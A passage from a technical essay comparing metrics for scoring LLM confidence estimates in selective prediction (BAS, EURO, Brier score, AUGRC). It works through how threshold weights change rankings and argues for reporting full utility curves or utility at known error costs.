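BAS is in the table because it is also presented as weighting every threshold equally. On its scale, a correct answer always scores 1, and the loss from a wrong one grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − t converts these scores to EURO's scale, where BAS's equal weights become 1/(1 − t). Under BAS, a wrong answer at 99% confidence therefore counts 19 times as much as one at 50%, compared with about four times under the Brier score.

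Estienne and colleagues arrived at the same metric in a different way. In their family of metrics, a parameter n sets the weights. With n = 1, all rejection costs count equally, and with n = 0, low rejection costs, which mean high thresholds, count most. They recommend n = 0 when a wrong answer would have severe consequences. For open-ended questions, their formula with n = 0 is exactly one minus BAS, although the BAS paper describes BAS as a uniform average.

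EURO's weights also depend on the model's accuracy. When half the answers are correct, the area under the EURO curve equals one minus the Brier score, so all thresholds get equal weight. At other accuracies, dividing by the oracle's utility makes the weights unequal. If a model is right 90% of the time, thresholds near 1 get nine times the weight of thresholds near 0, and the ratio reverses if it is right 10% of the time. This is odd, because customers' costs don't change when the model improves.

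Schneider and colleagues prove that calibration error and the area under the retention curve, which is closely related to AUGRC, match no distribution of costs. When a customer acts on a fixed threshold, the utility from one answer depends only on that answer's confidence and whether it is correct, but its contribution to a ranking metric also depends on the confidence of all the other answers.

They propose that developers choose a plausible distribution of costs, average the utility over it, and repeat this with several distributions. This seems right, because it at least makes the weights open to criticism. Their evidence that this method picks better systems is weaker. In a test with wind farm operators who decide whether to sell electricity in advance, their metrics had a median rank correlation of 0.16 with the operators' profits, compared with −0.16 for log loss, and the range across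 repeated tests included negative values for both.

### Two estimators that trade places

The choice of weights matters most when one estimator is better at low error costs and another at high error costs. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Estimator A, which is good at recognizing safe answers, assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 40 answers, of which 38 are correct, and 0.20 to the other 60, of which 12 are correct. Estimator B, which is good at recognizing bad answers, assigns 0.05 to 40 answers, of which 2 are correct, and 0.80 to the other 60, of which 48 are correct. Both estimators are perfectly calibrated.

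| Threshold t | Penalty L | EURO of A | EURO of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Area over all thresholds | | 0.885 | 0.885 |

The two estimators have the same area, calibration error and AUGRC. But at a penalty of 9, A releases 40 answers and earns 38 − 2 × 9 = 20 points, while B releases nothing and earns 0. At a penalty of 0.11, A releases everything and earns 44.4 points, while B filters out the worst answers and earns 46.7. A is therefore the better choice for a clinic, and B for a brainstorming tool. An equal average scores them the same, but giving more weight to high penalties would favor A, and giving more weight to low penalties would favor B.

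Rankings also flip with real models. In the MMLU results, raw confidence beat histogram recalibration at low risk, 0.90 to 0.87, but lost at high risk, 0.54 to 0.71. Estienne and colleagues found another case when they checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 455 trivia questions by hand. They compared the probability the model stated, the probability of its answer's tokens, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. In this comparison, lower scores are better. With n = 1, the stated probability was the best of the three, at 0.113 against 0.117 and 0.121. With n = 0, it was the worst, at 0.503, while the token probability scored 0.213. The model got about 6% of the questions wrong, so a few very confident errors probably account for most of the change.

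### A curve, a range or a single cost

A developer who knows nothing about the customers' costs should publish the whole curve of EURO against the threshold. If one estimator's curve is higher everywhere, every customer who acts on the stated probabilities should prefer it, and nobody needs to agree on weights. If the curves cross, each customer can choose an estimator by checking whether their penalty is above or below the crossing point, which is 1 for A and B. A leaderboard that needs a single number can still use the area under the curve, provided it states the weights.

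More often, the developer knows roughly what errors and reviews cost. Suppose an error costs a customer $100, reviewers err in 2% of cases, and a review costs between $5 and $15 depending on who is available. The thresholds then range from 0.83 to 0.93. Estimator A is better throughout that range, so the developer can choose it without knowing the exact cost of a review or considering performance at a threshold of 0.2. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest a partial AUGRC when some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant. Subramani and colleagues narrow the range by dividing it into thirds, but their high-risk third covers every penalty above 2, which is too wide for a clinic.

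A company that sets a limit on its error rate, instead of a cost per error, needs to compare systems across a range of limits. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes the threshold for each target error rate in an operational range and measures how much the actual error rate on new cases differs from the target. This shows when a system ranks its answers well but misses the target error rate, a failure that an area-based metric can hide.

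When the costs are known and fixed, evaluators should report the system's utility at those costs, along with its coverage and selective risk. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a selection policy that did well at coverages of 50% to 70% and worse at 80%. Its area under the risk curve was good, but that would not help a hospital that needs the system to handle 80% of cases.

If there are a few known error costs, the score needs to be calculated separately for each before averaging. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns against combining pooled results with an average threshold. Its trained selector answered 30.9% of the TriviaQA questions when results were pooled across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With the average threshold of 0.75, these figures give a score of 0.309 × (1 − 0.145 − 0.75) = 0.032. The true average is higher,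 at 0.042, because the selector answered more questions at the lower threshold, where each correct answer adds more to the score and each error subtracts less.
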